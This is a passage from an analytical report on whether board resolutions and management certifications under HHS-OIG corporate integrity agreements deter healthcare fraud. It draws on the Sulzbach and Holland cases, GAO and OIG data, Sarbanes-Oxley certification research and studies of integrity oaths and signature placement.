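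The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described what happened next in *United States of America v. Sulzbach* (2010), resolving disputed facts in the government's favor. In 1995 the company bought a group of hospitals and renamed itself Tenet. One of the hospitals, North Ridge in Fort Lauderdale, employed doctors under contracts that Sulzbach had played no part in negotiating. The Stark law, the federal ban on self-referral, bars a hospital from billing Medicare for patients referred by doctors with whom it has certain financial relationships.

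In February 1997, Tony Bennett, the finance chief of the Tenet unit that managed doctors' practices in Florida, wrote a memo explaining why he thought some of these contracts were illegal. His supervisor forwarded it to Sulzbach, who met Bennett in late March with outside lawyers. A second-year associate at one of the law firms then reviewed the contracts and wrote a report on possible Stark violations, which she finished in May and revised slightly in June.

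On June 27, Tenet sent its annual report to HHS with Sulzbach's certification and no mention of the contracts. She certified again in June 1998.

She apparently tried to fix the problem between the two certifications. According to O'Neil and Waterhouse's *Chief Compliance and Legal Counsel*, she wrote a memo about a month after the first one, telling a colleague to make the changes the outside lawyers had recommended. She warned him that Tenet might otherwise have to disclose the matter and asked for a written update within 30 days. The government suggested that she never followed up. The memo supports the view that she acted in good faith, but it also makes it harder to argue that she knew of no serious problem when she signed in 1998.

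Sulzbach said she had concluded that the agreement didn't require her to disclose the contracts. The government replied that there was no evidence she had held this view at the time. Sulzbach also described the law firm's report as a draft that the firm never issued to Tenet.

The Justice Department sued Christi Sulzbach under the False Claims Act in September 2007, although she had not prepared or submitted any of the hospital's claims. *US v Christi R Sulzbach Complaint* alleged that her certifications had allowed Tenet to bill Medicare for millions of dollars it wasn't entitled to. Tenet had already paid $22.5 million over the same contracts in 2004, but that settlement did not release her. O'Neil and Waterhouse regarded the suit as a new theory of liability, under which someone could owe three times the value of claims she had never handled.

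No court ruled on the theory. The government can sue under the False Claims Act within six years of a violation, or within three years of when the responsible officials knew or should have known the important facts, up to ten years after the violation. The last violation the government alleged was in August 1999. The two sides had agreed to pause the deadline, so the court treated the suit as filed in December 2006, about 16 months after the six-year limit had passed. The government therefore had to show that the responsible officials neither knew nor should have known the important facts before December 14, 2003.

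The government argued that it had no real proof of what Sulzbach personally knew until 2006, when Tenet handed over the law firm's report. Judge Kenneth Marra disagreed. Bennett had testified about their meeting in May 2000. On December 8, 2003, six days before the cutoff, government lawyers in the earlier case against Tenet had also told the court that Sulzbach's certifications were false. Marra dismissed the suit on April 16, 2010. According to ABA Journal's *Feds Waited Too Long to Pursue In-House Lawyer*, the ruling came just before a trial that Sulzbach's lawyer expected to last a month.

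The government had unusually good evidence of what Sulzbach knew, including a written warning and a witness who had explained it to her in person, but it still spent years trying to get the rest. In the earlier case, Tenet had claimed legal privilege over more than 15,000 documents, including the law firm's report and Sulzbach's memo. Those claims were easier to make because she was both a company lawyer and the person responsible for compliance. OIG's 2026 text forbids combining those roles, which should mean companies can claim privilege over fewer of a compliance officer's records.

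### United States v. Holland

John Holland ran North Fulton Hospital near Atlanta and later became Tenet's senior vice president of operations for its southern region. In that job, he was one of the managers who had to certify to OIG under the 2006 agreement. He certified that, to the best of his knowledge and except as the report described, Tenet complied with the agreement and with federal program requirements.

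Prosecutors alleged that he knew otherwise. Tenet hospitals paid more than $12 million to Clinica de la Mama, a chain of prenatal clinics whose patients were mostly undocumented Hispanic women. On paper, the money was for services such as translation and help with Medicaid forms. The government said Tenet was really paying the clinics to send women to its hospitals to give birth, so that the hospitals could bill Medicaid. Holland and the other defendants said that the services were legitimate and that lawyers had vetted the contracts.

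The certifications were central to the first indictment, in January 2017, which charged Holland with one count of mail fraud, one of health care fraud and two of major fraud against the United States. Tenet had mailed his certifications to OIG's monitor in Florida as part of its annual reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive of Tenet Healthcare Corporation Charged for Alleged Role*, Tenet received more than $10 billion in federal payments from 2007 through 2011 that it would not have received if OIG had excluded it.

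That figure shows how much was at stake for Tenet, but it is a poor estimate of what the alleged lies cost the government. It assumes OIG would have excluded one of the country's largest hospital chains if Holland had told the truth. When the government learned about the payments, it settled for $513 million and a monitor.

The certifications became less important as the charges changed. In March 2017 prosecutors added five counts of wire fraud. After a judge moved the case from Florida to Georgia, prosecutors obtained a new indictment in September that also charged William Moore, the former chief executive of Atlanta Medical Center, and Edmundo Cota, who ran the clinics. It charged Holland with conspiracy, paying bribes, wire fraud, falsifying corporate records and major fraud. It dropped the mail fraud count, which probably rested on the reports Tenet had mailed to OIG's monitor.

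The remaining major fraud count rested on a different certification. *United States v. Holland* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2019) describes it as a statement, in a hospital cost report submitted in August 2013, that the hospital's services complied with the Anti-Kickback Statute. Holland denied making it, saying cost reports were no longer part of his job by then. The court also dismissed the count about corporate records because prosecutors had brought it in the wrong district.

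The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive of a Tenet Hospital Charged Along With Clinic Owner* (2017) still described the false certifications to OIG as a means of carrying out the scheme, and prosecutors may also have relied on the certifications for some of the wire fraud counts. But the certifications, once central to the case, had become supporting evidence. One likely reason is that a cost report is easier to connect to a payment. Another may be that the usual time limit for a federal false statement charge is five years, and most of Holland's certifications under the agreement were older than that by January 2017.

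The case then stalled over evidence. The government named 55 people as conspirators without charging them and wanted to introduce about 83 statements by some of them, mostly through the testimony of two witnesses who had pleaded guilty. In November 2022, Judge Amy Totenberg refused to admit the statements because prosecutors hadn't shown that a conspiracy existed. Law360's *USA v. Holland et al* reported that she found "scant" evidence of willful misconduct. This was the closest any judge came to weighing the evidence behind the certifications.

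The government appealed, and on September 25, 2024 the Eleventh Circuit reversed Totenberg's decision. It held that she should have asked whether the speakers and the defendants were working together in a joint venture, which could be lawful. Neither side had made that argument to her. She scheduled the trial for September 2025.

The trial never took place, because Judge Totenberg permanently dismissed *United States of America v. John Holland, et al* on April 24, 2025. Federal law requires a trial within 70 days, not counting certain kinds of delay, and she found that the limit had passed long ago. As a separate ground, she held that the government had violated the defendants' constitutional right to a speedy trial. She considered the government only slightly more responsible than the defense for the delay. But at least five defense witnesses had died or become unavailable, including a lawyer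 who had reviewed the clinic contracts and who died while the government's appeal was pending.

The government probably didn't appeal the dismissal. As of August 2026, the dismissal was the latest entry in Law360's list of its coverage of the case, though news coverage can miss a court filing.

Nobody can say whether a jury would have convicted Holland. The hospitals had pleaded guilty, as had Tracey Cota, who helped run the clinics, and Gary Lang, a Tenet executive. The hospitals' pleas are fairly strong evidence that someone was paying for referrals, and if so, a statement that Tenet complied with the law was wrong. But because of the knowledge qualifier, prosecutors also had to prove that Holland understood the contracts to be illegal, and the lawyers' approval of them would have given him a serious defense.

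### Whether lost cases deter anyone

Sulzbach and Holland both suffered from their cases, though neither lost. Sulzbach spent two and a half years as a defendant, facing a demand for tens of millions of dollars. Holland was under indictment for more than eight years. Totenberg found that Holland and his two co-defendants had lost their livelihoods, spent heavily on lawyers and lived with constant anxiety. Her order gives executives good reason to be careful about signing.

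Even so, the deterrent is probably weak, first because signers are so seldom held liable. Company officers signed about 2,600 report certifications under the agreements GAO counted, and Holland's is one known prosecution of a signer under those agreements. Even if ten others escaped notice, there would be more than 200 certifications for every case. Smaller cases may well have ended in a quiet settlement or exclusion, but those don't deter other executives who never hear about them.

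The second problem is that a long case burdens an honest signer nearly as much as a liar, and deterrence depends on the difference. If a careful executive thinks she could also spend eight years under indictment, she may refuse to certify, or insist on so many exceptions that the certification gives OIG very little information. A dishonest executive may notice that neither defendant was ultimately held liable.

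Directors have even less reason to fear liability. A committee of Tenet's board had to adopt resolutions under the second agreement, but the Holland indictment charged only two hospital executives and the head of the clinics. It is easier to prove that a manager knew about a particular contract than that a director lied by joining a collective statement.

Delay weakened both cases more than anything else. Sulzbach's certifications were ten years old when the government sued, and Holland's went back almost as far when prosecutors first charged him. The government tends to settle with the company first and pursue individuals later, as it did with Tenet both times. By then the time limits for bringing a case have nearly run out and witnesses have begun to forget. A regulator that wanted signers to fear liability would have to collect evidence of what they know when they sign, instead of trying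 to reconstruct it a decade later.

### The burden on compliance officers

People who work in compliance also object that this kind of liability falls on the wrong person. O'Neil and Waterhouse warned that chief compliance and legal officers were becoming targets, as finance executives had before them. They accepted that Sulzbach was responsible for investigating violations and reporting them to HHS, but were concerned that the government was using a law about false claims against someone who had nothing to do with the claims.

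The design of a compliance program makes this worse, because employees are supposed to report the most serious problems to the compliance officer, preferably in writing. The officer therefore ends up with written proof of what he or she knew, while the executive who negotiated an illegal contract may have written nothing down. An officer who fears being sued might prefer a phone call to a memo, or send a complaint to outside lawyers and hope that their report stays privileged. Either would make the program less useful to the company and to OIG.

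The objection is weaker against personal liability in general. Holland was an operations executive, and prosecutors alleged that he knew about the payments because he had helped arrange them. OIG now also collects certifications from chief executives and managers, so there are more people the government could sue. If it still sues the compliance officer first because that officer has the documents, the extra signatures won't help much.

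A compliance officer can reduce the risk of being held liable by disclosing a doubtful matter as an exception, even if lawyers are still debating it. Sulzbach could have told HHS in June 1997 that an employee had questioned some doctors' contracts and that outside counsel was reviewing them. Tenet might have had to repay Medicare sooner, but she would have been much harder to sue.

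## Whether companies behave better under these agreements

The government rarely pursues the people who sign the certifications, so the certifications would have to work mainly by changing how a company is run. There is decent evidence that companies build better compliance systems under a CIA, but very little evidence that they commit less fraud. None of the available studies isolates the effect of board resolutions or management certifications.

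### Companies with more than one agreement

In a supplement to its report, GAO (2018) named the 15 companies and institutions that had more than one agreement between July 2005 and July 2017. CVS Caremark had four, and the ambulance company Rural/Metro and the nursing home chain Life Care Centers of America had three each. The other 12 had two each and included three drug makers (Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi-Aventis), the device maker Medtronic and several hospital groups. OIG also extended five agreements after new settlements, by one year for CVS, Bayer and the hospital company Straub, three years for Serono and five years for Novartis.

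CVS is on both lists, so 19 of about 633 signers, or 3 percent, had a second agreement or an extension. Drug makers signed 37 of the agreements GAO counted, and six of the roughly 34 companies involved, or about 18 percent, are on one of the lists, compared with about 2 percent of other signers. A company with dozens of products and thousands of sales representatives has more chances to break the law than a single medical practice, and more employees who might report it, so the difference doesn't prove that drug makers learn less from a CIA.

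The 3 percent figure probably understates repeat misconduct. The count leaves out companies whose other agreement fell outside those twelve years, such as Tenet and Quest. Fraud cases also take a long time to settle, about 13 years from the start of the alleged conduct in Quest's case. And after OIG raised its damage threshold in 2014, a smaller second offense would not normally have led to another agreement.

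Some second agreements don't result from a new offense. When a nursing home company under a CIA sells homes or splits up, OIG sometimes requires a "successor agreement" from the new owner or the new company. By June 2008, 19 of the 35 nursing home companies that had signed quality-of-care CIAs had signed successor agreements.

### Nursing homes

Those figures come from HHS-OIG's *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009), the most detailed study of what companies do under a CIA. It covers 15 companies with 1,104 nursing homes. OIG read the companies' records, interviewed executives, and reviewed 168 reports by the independent monitors who inspected the homes.

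All 15 companies improved their policies, training and internal checks. The monitors made 611 recommendations or criticisms, and OIG could trace what happened to 485 of them. The companies acted on 75 percent of those 485, and the monitors repeated another 6 percent in later reports. The monitors never mentioned most of the rest again, which they took as a sign that the companies had fixed the problems.

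The results were worse inside individual homes. OIG asked a sample of 407 homes for 18 months of minutes from the committees that are supposed to find and correct poor care. At the four largest companies, 9, 10, 34 and 55 percent of homes had minutes showing consistent follow-up on their own action plans. Some homes may have followed up without recording it. Still, a board that looked only at headquarters could have honestly called the program effective while most of the homes were not carrying it out.

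Executives at every company named at least one benefit of the CIA, and some called it a useful "hammer" for forcing changes through. Two companies replaced all their corporate officers during their agreements. One nursing home administrator disliked the new procedures so much that she kept the manuals in her car, and her company replaced her. The compliance officers all said they had enough authority. These interviews are the closest thing found to a survey of compliance officers working under CIAs. But OIG could penalize the companies, so the people it interviewed had good reason to be positive.

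The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. OIG also declined to judge whether care improved, because the industry had no agreed standard for, say, an acceptable number of falls. But it didn't need such a standard to compare falls before and after each agreement, or with falls at similar homes elsewhere. It published some of the necessary data in the appendixes.

The study is also hard to apply to certification because the monitors had wide access to the homes, their staff and their records. OIG's summary of the usual terms of these agreements mentions neither board resolutions nor management certifications.

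### Drug makers and hospitals

In January 2009, Eli Lilly agreed to pay $1.415 billion and sign a CIA over its marketing of the antipsychotic olanzapine for unapproved uses, such as dementia. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for such "off-label" uses, but companies may not promote them. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims to track 25,471 new adult users of olanzapine from 2004 to 2011. It compared states that had joined the federal case, states that had sued separately, and states that had done neither.

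The study found no drop in off-label prescribing after the settlement. In the states that joined the federal case, the rate of new off-label users had been falling by 1.8 percent a month. After the settlement, it rose by about 0.2 percent a month. In the states that had taken no action, the rate kept falling at about the same pace.

This is weaker evidence against CIAs than it looks. Lilly's agreement applied to the whole company, so none of the three groups shows what would have happened without it. The study also measured what doctors prescribed, not what Lilly's sales representatives told them. The promotion in the federal case ran from 1999 to 2005, and by 2009 many doctors may have been prescribing the drug out of habit. The data covered one drug and came from one insurer. An earlier study of the seizure drug Neurontin is no more useful, because cheaper generic versions arrived around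 the time of that settlement.

The evidence on hospitals is more encouraging but just as hard to attribute to corporate integrity agreements. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Hospitals, Physicians Investigated for Unnecessary Angioplasties* (2020) describes research by David Howard and Nihar Desai, who found a steep decline in angioplasties (procedures to open blocked heart arteries) at hospitals under federal investigation. They identified 16 such hospitals, 14 of which settled. They examined eight, according to the Lown Institute's *Two ways to stop unnecessary stenting*. At three of the 16, cardiologists went to prison. Losing one prolific cardiologist could greatly reduce the number of procedures even if the hospital's compliance program had not improved.

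### Lasting programs or a cost of doing business

OIG's stated aim is to strengthen a company's compliance program so that it can prevent future problems, or find, report and correct them. The nursing home study is the best evidence that the agreements achieve this. One company turned the training system it had built for its CIA into a product it sold to other nursing homes. But OIG did not check whether the improvements lasted after the agreements ended.

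Critics think large companies treat the agreements and the fines as an ordinary expense. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this case in *Big Penalties for Big Pharma* after Pfizer agreed in 2009 to pay $2.3 billion over its marketing of four drugs. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that this was less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales and that the company had already entered three CIAs. This is the critics' best evidence, because Pfizer had repeatedly promised to run a program meant to prevent such cases.

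POGO's broader figures are less persuasive. It counted $10.5 billion in penalties against four drug companies, but $8.25 billion of that appears to come from Merck's settlement of lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx and a tax settlement by GlaxoSmithKline, neither of which a CIA is meant to prevent.

The critics are probably right that the largest drug makers have little reason to fear exclusion. Excluding one would deprive Medicare patients of its drugs, and according to an article on Mondaq, OIG "virtually never" excludes drug or device companies. A nursing home chain can't be nearly as confident of avoiding exclusion. Two of the 15 companies in OIG's study resisted their monitors until OIG demanded penalties, and then cooperated, though penalties of that size would hardly matter to a company as large as Pfizer.

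### Why the question is hard

Companies sign a CIA after an unusually bad period, so many would have improved anyway. The manager responsible may have left, or the investigation may have frightened everyone else. Comparing conduct before and after the agreement would therefore overstate the CIA's effect. Comparing signers with ordinary companies would understate it, because the signers were probably worse to begin with.

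Closer monitoring also uncovers more violations, so a company's record can look worse even as its behavior improves. Suppose a company sends 1,000 wrong claims a year and auditors catch 5 percent of them, or 50. Under a CIA it sends only 500, but the auditors now catch 30 percent, or 150, which is three times as many as before.

A company on the 2026 terms takes on most of its duties within four months. Even if its billing clearly improved the next year, that wouldn't show which duty caused the improvement, and the signed board resolutions and management certifications may not have contributed.

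### A comparison that could work

A fairer test would look only at companies that settled fraud cases and group them by how OIG treated them afterward. HHS-OIG's *Fraud Risk and Heightened Scrutiny* gives the number of companies in each group for 2022.

| What happened after the settlement | Companies in 2022 | How they differ from companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a CIA | 37 | |
| OIG reserved its right to exclude and took no further action | 193 | OIG thought they posed less risk |
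| OIG released its right after the company reported itself | 6 | They were honest enough, or worried enough, to come forward |
| Refused a CIA and went on the heightened scrutiny list | 1 | They doubted that OIG would exclude them |

OIG's 37 is higher than the 28 CIAs that Bass, Berry & Sims counted for that year, probably because OIG included agreements with small practices.

The companies that refused a CIA are in some ways the best comparison, because OIG thought they needed one too. Until October 2018, outsiders couldn't tell them apart from companies OIG had chosen to leave alone, as Compliance Cosmos' *OIG's Fraud Risk Indicator* explains. OIG then began publishing the names of companies that refused. Two dental companies, ImmediaDent of Indiana and Samson Dental Partners, which had settled for $5.1 million, were among the first. The health system UCHealth joined the list in 2024,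 according to Mondaq's *Additional Health Care Provider Joins the OIG's Heightened Scrutiny List in 2024*.

However, HHS-OIG's list of companies that refused integrity agreements has only 14 entries. If 3 of the 14 settled another fraud case within ten years, the true rate for similar companies could be anywhere from about 5 to 51 percent. Their records also aren't evidence of what happens without oversight, because OIG can still monitor them.

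Some companies also refuse at first and later sign. Christ Hospital in Cincinnati turned down a CIA as costly, burdensome and unnecessary, then agreed after the government threatened its Medicare and Medicaid payments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cincinnati's Christ Hospital Enters Corporate Integrity Agreement to Keep Medicare Status*). The companies that remain on the list may be those with the best lawyers or the most patients who depend on them.

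The companies OIG left alone are numerous enough to study, but they were less risky from the start. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing larger companies just above and just below OIG's $1 million damage threshold, which should be similar apart from the agreement. They could also compare companies that caused between $100,000 and $1 million in damage before and after OIG raised the threshold.

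Shi (2022) faced a similar problem in studying Medicare audits. The auditing firms earn a share of the payments they correct, so they target the claims most likely to be wrong. Shi compared hospitals that had more aggressive auditors with hospitals that had less aggressive ones, and concluded that the extra monitoring was worth its cost in the medium run.

The fairest outcome to measure for CIAs would be errors in a random sample of Medicare claims, checked by reviewers who don't know which companies signed one. Studies of nursing homes could add falls, pressure sores and staffing. New fraud settlements are easier to count but take too long to appear. The reports of probable violations that companies send OIG under a CIA would be misleading, because the other groups don't have to send them. Measurements should start before the investigation, since companies often begin to improve as soon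 as they learn about it.

Researchers can find the settlements and the companies that refused agreements in public records, and can apply for Medicare claims data. But they would need OIG to provide its estimates of the damage each company caused. Older agreements can be hard to find. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, looked into a nursing home owner whose previous business had signed a CIA in 2006. The agreement was no longer on OIG's website, so the group couldn't learn whether he had complied with it.

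Even this design would leave some doubt. OIG considers more than damage when it decides whether to seek an agreement, and a company that knows about the threshold will try to negotiate the estimate down to just below it. Few companies fall near the threshold in any year. The result would also measure the effect of the whole agreement, so it wouldn't show whether the signatures mattered.

### Testing the signatures themselves

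Five of the 23 older CIAs in GAO's sample gave the board no specific duties, and nearly half required no management certifications. Researchers could therefore make a rough comparison of later conduct at companies with and without each requirement. The comparison could be misleading, though, because OIG may have asked for more signatures from the companies it trusted least. New agreements will offer little variation because the 2026 text includes both requirements.

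An experiment would be much better, and OIG could run one without changing the agreements' text, because it can already name additional certifying managers. At each large company, it could choose half the department managers at random and require only those to certify. Auditors who didn't know which managers had certified would then check claims from every department.

Suppose 20 companies with ten departments each took part, and the auditors checked 50 claims per department. If the error rate was 6 percent in departments whose managers didn't sign, the experiment would probably detect a fall to about 3.5 percent in departments whose managers did, assuming that errors cluster moderately in badly run departments. It could easily miss a smaller improvement. It might also understate the effect, because managers who didn't sign might become more careful too if they expected to be chosen the next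 year.

Board resolutions would be harder to test because each company has only one board. With 15 to 40 new agreements a year, OIG would need many years to detect an effect unless it was very large.

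## What studies of personal certification have found

The largest body of evidence on personal certification comes from finance. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every US public company have had to certify each quarterly and annual report. Regulators have also tried personal accountability at British banks, Facebook and companies that settle criminal cases.

A signature could change how a company behaves in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

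| Mechanism | What the signer thinks | What should happen if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | "They could fine or jail me if this is false" | Regulators punish false signers often enough for others to notice |
| Duty to inquire | "I'd better check before I sign" | Signers demand more evidence and find problems earlier |
| Bargaining power | "I won't sign until you fix this" | People refuse or threaten to refuse, and the company changes something |
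| Personal honesty | "I gave my word" | People lie less even when the penalties stay the same |

Fear of liability can work against the duty to inquire when, as with OIG's knowledge qualifier, signers answer only for what they know.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 (*Corporate responsibility for financial reports* in the U.S. Code) requires a company's principal executive and finance officers to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no important false statement and presents the company's finances fairly.

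They must also state that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, which are the checks meant to catch errors and fraud, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. The knowledge qualifier does not cover these statements about their own work.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification and makes it a crime to sign it falsely. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years. Recklessness is not enough for a conviction. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues that Congress should make reckless certification a crime too, so that the reports are more accurate.

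### How often signers are punished

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act under section 302 against an officer who was merely negligent, but it rarely does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 against chief executives and chief financial officers over false certifications. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024 alone.

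In more than twenty years, the SEC had never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and had apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. It normally adds a certification charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. Most of the officers it pursues work at small companies. In their full article, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) describe enforcement against the leaders of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent."

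If about 4,000 listed companies each filed four reports a year with two signatures, their officers signed some 160,000 certifications in those five years. That is more than 6,600 certifications for every SEC action, compared with roughly 520 for every OIG letter about a false certification. But OIG sends its letters to the company, so they are less frightening for the signer.

Investors who sue over false certifications also face an August 2023 ruling, *New England Carpenters v. DeCarlo*, in which a federal appeals court held that section 302 certifications are statements of opinion. According to *Securities Litigation* (2023), the court relied on the fact that officers certify "based on" their knowledge. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023) explains that the investors lost this part of the case because they hadn't adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved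 what they signed or failed to make a meaningful inquiry.

The ruling concerns securities law, so it doesn't bind OIG. But OIG uses a similar qualifier, and a director accused of a false resolution could make the same argument about any part of it except the statement that the board made a reasonable inquiry, which has no qualifier.

### Richard Scrushy

The best-known prosecution under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud without his knowledge and were blaming him to get lighter sentences.

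On June 28, 2005, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy of all 36 counts. Most of those counts had nothing to do with certification, so the verdict doesn't show that the new law was badly written. Prosecutors struggled to prove what Scrushy knew, as they later would with John Holland, a senior executive at Tenet. In 2009 a state judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

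Two of the finance chiefs, William Owens and Weston Smith, did plead guilty to charges that included false certification. A prosecutor can use that kind of charge to persuade a subordinate to testify, even if it's hard to prove against the boss.

### What investors learned from the first signatures

On June 27, 2002, before Congress passed the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The order is a better test of certification than the Act because it required nothing else, but it is an imperfect test because the Act became law about two weeks before most of the statements were due.

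In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the 688 companies with a deadline of August 14. They found no significant abnormal returns, meaning share price movements beyond what the wider market would explain, for companies that certified or for those that didn't. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad."

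The SEC counted only 16 companies that failed to certify, as Mondo Visione reported, and investors already knew that these companies were bankrupt or had accounting problems. A refusal by a company with a good reputation might have moved its share price a great deal, but there was none to study.

Other researchers who studied the same order disagreed. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and Lont found that prices became more volatile around the certification dates, but they found no significant abnormal returns. Zhang and Wiersema argue in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification* (2009) that the reaction depended on the chief executive's background.

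The most useful result concerns banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 companies that own banks and estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85 to 1 percent. The gain on the day of certification was statistically significant only for companies that certified at least five days early, perhaps because the first few certifications reassured investors about the other companies.

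The gains were larger at banks that outsiders would find harder to assess. Analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also varied less in the following year. The signatures apparently reassured investors who had been unsure, though they didn't separate honest banks from dishonest ones, because all 40 companies certified.

All of these studies measure what investors believed. They don't show whether executives checked their accounts more carefully or whether the accounts were true. HealthSouth's officers also swore to their reports in August 2002, and those reports were false.

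### Whether the accounts became more honest

A company can make its profits look better by changing its accounting, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills than is likely. Researchers call this accrual-based earnings management. A company can also change what it does, for example by offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales or by cutting research. Researchers call this real earnings management.

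Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both types of earnings management in data on 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated what each company's accounting adjustments should have been, given its industry, sales and equipment, and treated unusually large differences from those estimates as signs of manipulation. They made similar estimates for cash flow, production costs and spending in areas such as research and advertising.

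"Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods" found that accounting manipulation rose steadily before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, especially in 2000 and 2001, and fell afterward. But after the Act, companies made more real business decisions to manipulate their earnings. The paper suggests that they switched to this method, which is harder to detect but costs shareholders more.

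A certification could encourage this kind of switch. A finance chief who postpones maintenance to meet an earnings target can truthfully certify the accounts, because the company did spend less. In a survey that Cohen and his coauthors cite, 80 percent of respondents said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.

However, the study can't show that the signatures caused either change. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and required companies to assess their internal controls. Executives had just watched prosecutors arrest other executives on television. The authors say they can't separate the Act's effects from those of the scandals and enforcement around it. Their combined measure of real manipulation was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before anyone had to certify.

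Later work makes the switch look less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) tried to replicate the original study in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, with mixed success. They supported many of its conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on how researchers set up the analysis. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that both kinds of manipulation fell at first. Accounting manipulation then returned to its old level while real manipulation stayed lower, which is nearly the opposite of a lasting switch.

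Accounting manipulation probably fell for a few years, and certification may have contributed. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to certify were less likely to inflate their income. But honest companies are probably also more willing to volunteer, so this finding doesn't settle whether certification itself reduces manipulation.

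### An oath that added no new penalty

The best attempt to isolate the effect of a personal commitment comes from the Netherlands. On May 17, 2016, the Dutch accountants' institute required all active members to take an oath of integrity. The institute wanted to improve auditing, but the rule also applied to chief executives and chief financial officers who were registered accountants. They had qualified before anyone expected an oath, so they hadn't chosen the profession because of it.

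Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When executives pledge integrity*, compared 837 companies over the three years before and after the rule. About 15 percent had an executive who had to take the oath. At those companies, accounting adjustments that raised income fell by about 0.16 standard deviations relative to the others, and two measures of real earnings manipulation fell by 0.12 and 0.13.

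The effects are modest, but the executives faced the same penalties for misreporting as before. Two checks tested whether accountants had reacted differently to something else that happened in 2016. Belgian companies run by people with accounting backgrounds showed no similar change, and the Dutch result held when the comparison group was executives with inactive accounting registrations.

*Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), by the same researchers, adds that the oath had no effect when the accountant who took it was the chief executive. They think this is because chief executives don't usually run financial reporting. If they are right, a regulator should want a signature from the person who controls the work, even if someone more senior could sign.

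The study covers only 84 finance chiefs and 40 chief executives with accounting degrees, and three years is too short to tell whether the effect lasts. The oath is also a general promise about future conduct, whereas an OIG certification is mostly a statement about a period that has ended. That difference may explain why both kinds of manipulation fell. Someone who has promised to act with integrity can't easily excuse a misleading budget cut by pointing out that the accounts are accurate.

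### The experiments on signing first

For several years, the most popular idea about signatures was to have people sign at the top of a form. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that signing first made people more honest by reminding them of their morals before they could cheat.

In the main laboratory experiment, 101 people solved math puzzles for $1 each and then reported their own scores on a form that resembled a tax return. The researchers could secretly check the true scores. Of those who signed at the bottom of the form, 79 percent exaggerated, compared with 37 percent of those who signed at the top. A field experiment with 13,488 car insurance records seemed to confirm the result. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at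 the bottom, which could raise their premiums.

The finding did not replicate. The original authors and two colleagues, Kristal and Whillans, ran six new studies with 5,794 people, including a repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported that the position of the signature made no difference in any of the six.

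They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. The blog's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) presented evidence that someone else had tampered with the data from the puzzle experiment. Several rows appeared to have been moved from one group to another, and those rows showed a very large effect.

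These results don't show that signatures are useless, because both groups signed. Kristal and her colleagues warn against applying their result to oaths in general. They also mention two experiments that compared signing at the bottom with not signing at all, and neither found a difference. Those two experiments are more relevant to a CIA than the famous result about where people sign, because OIG's signers also sign after the events they describe. Still, two experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

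### What remains of the honesty mechanism

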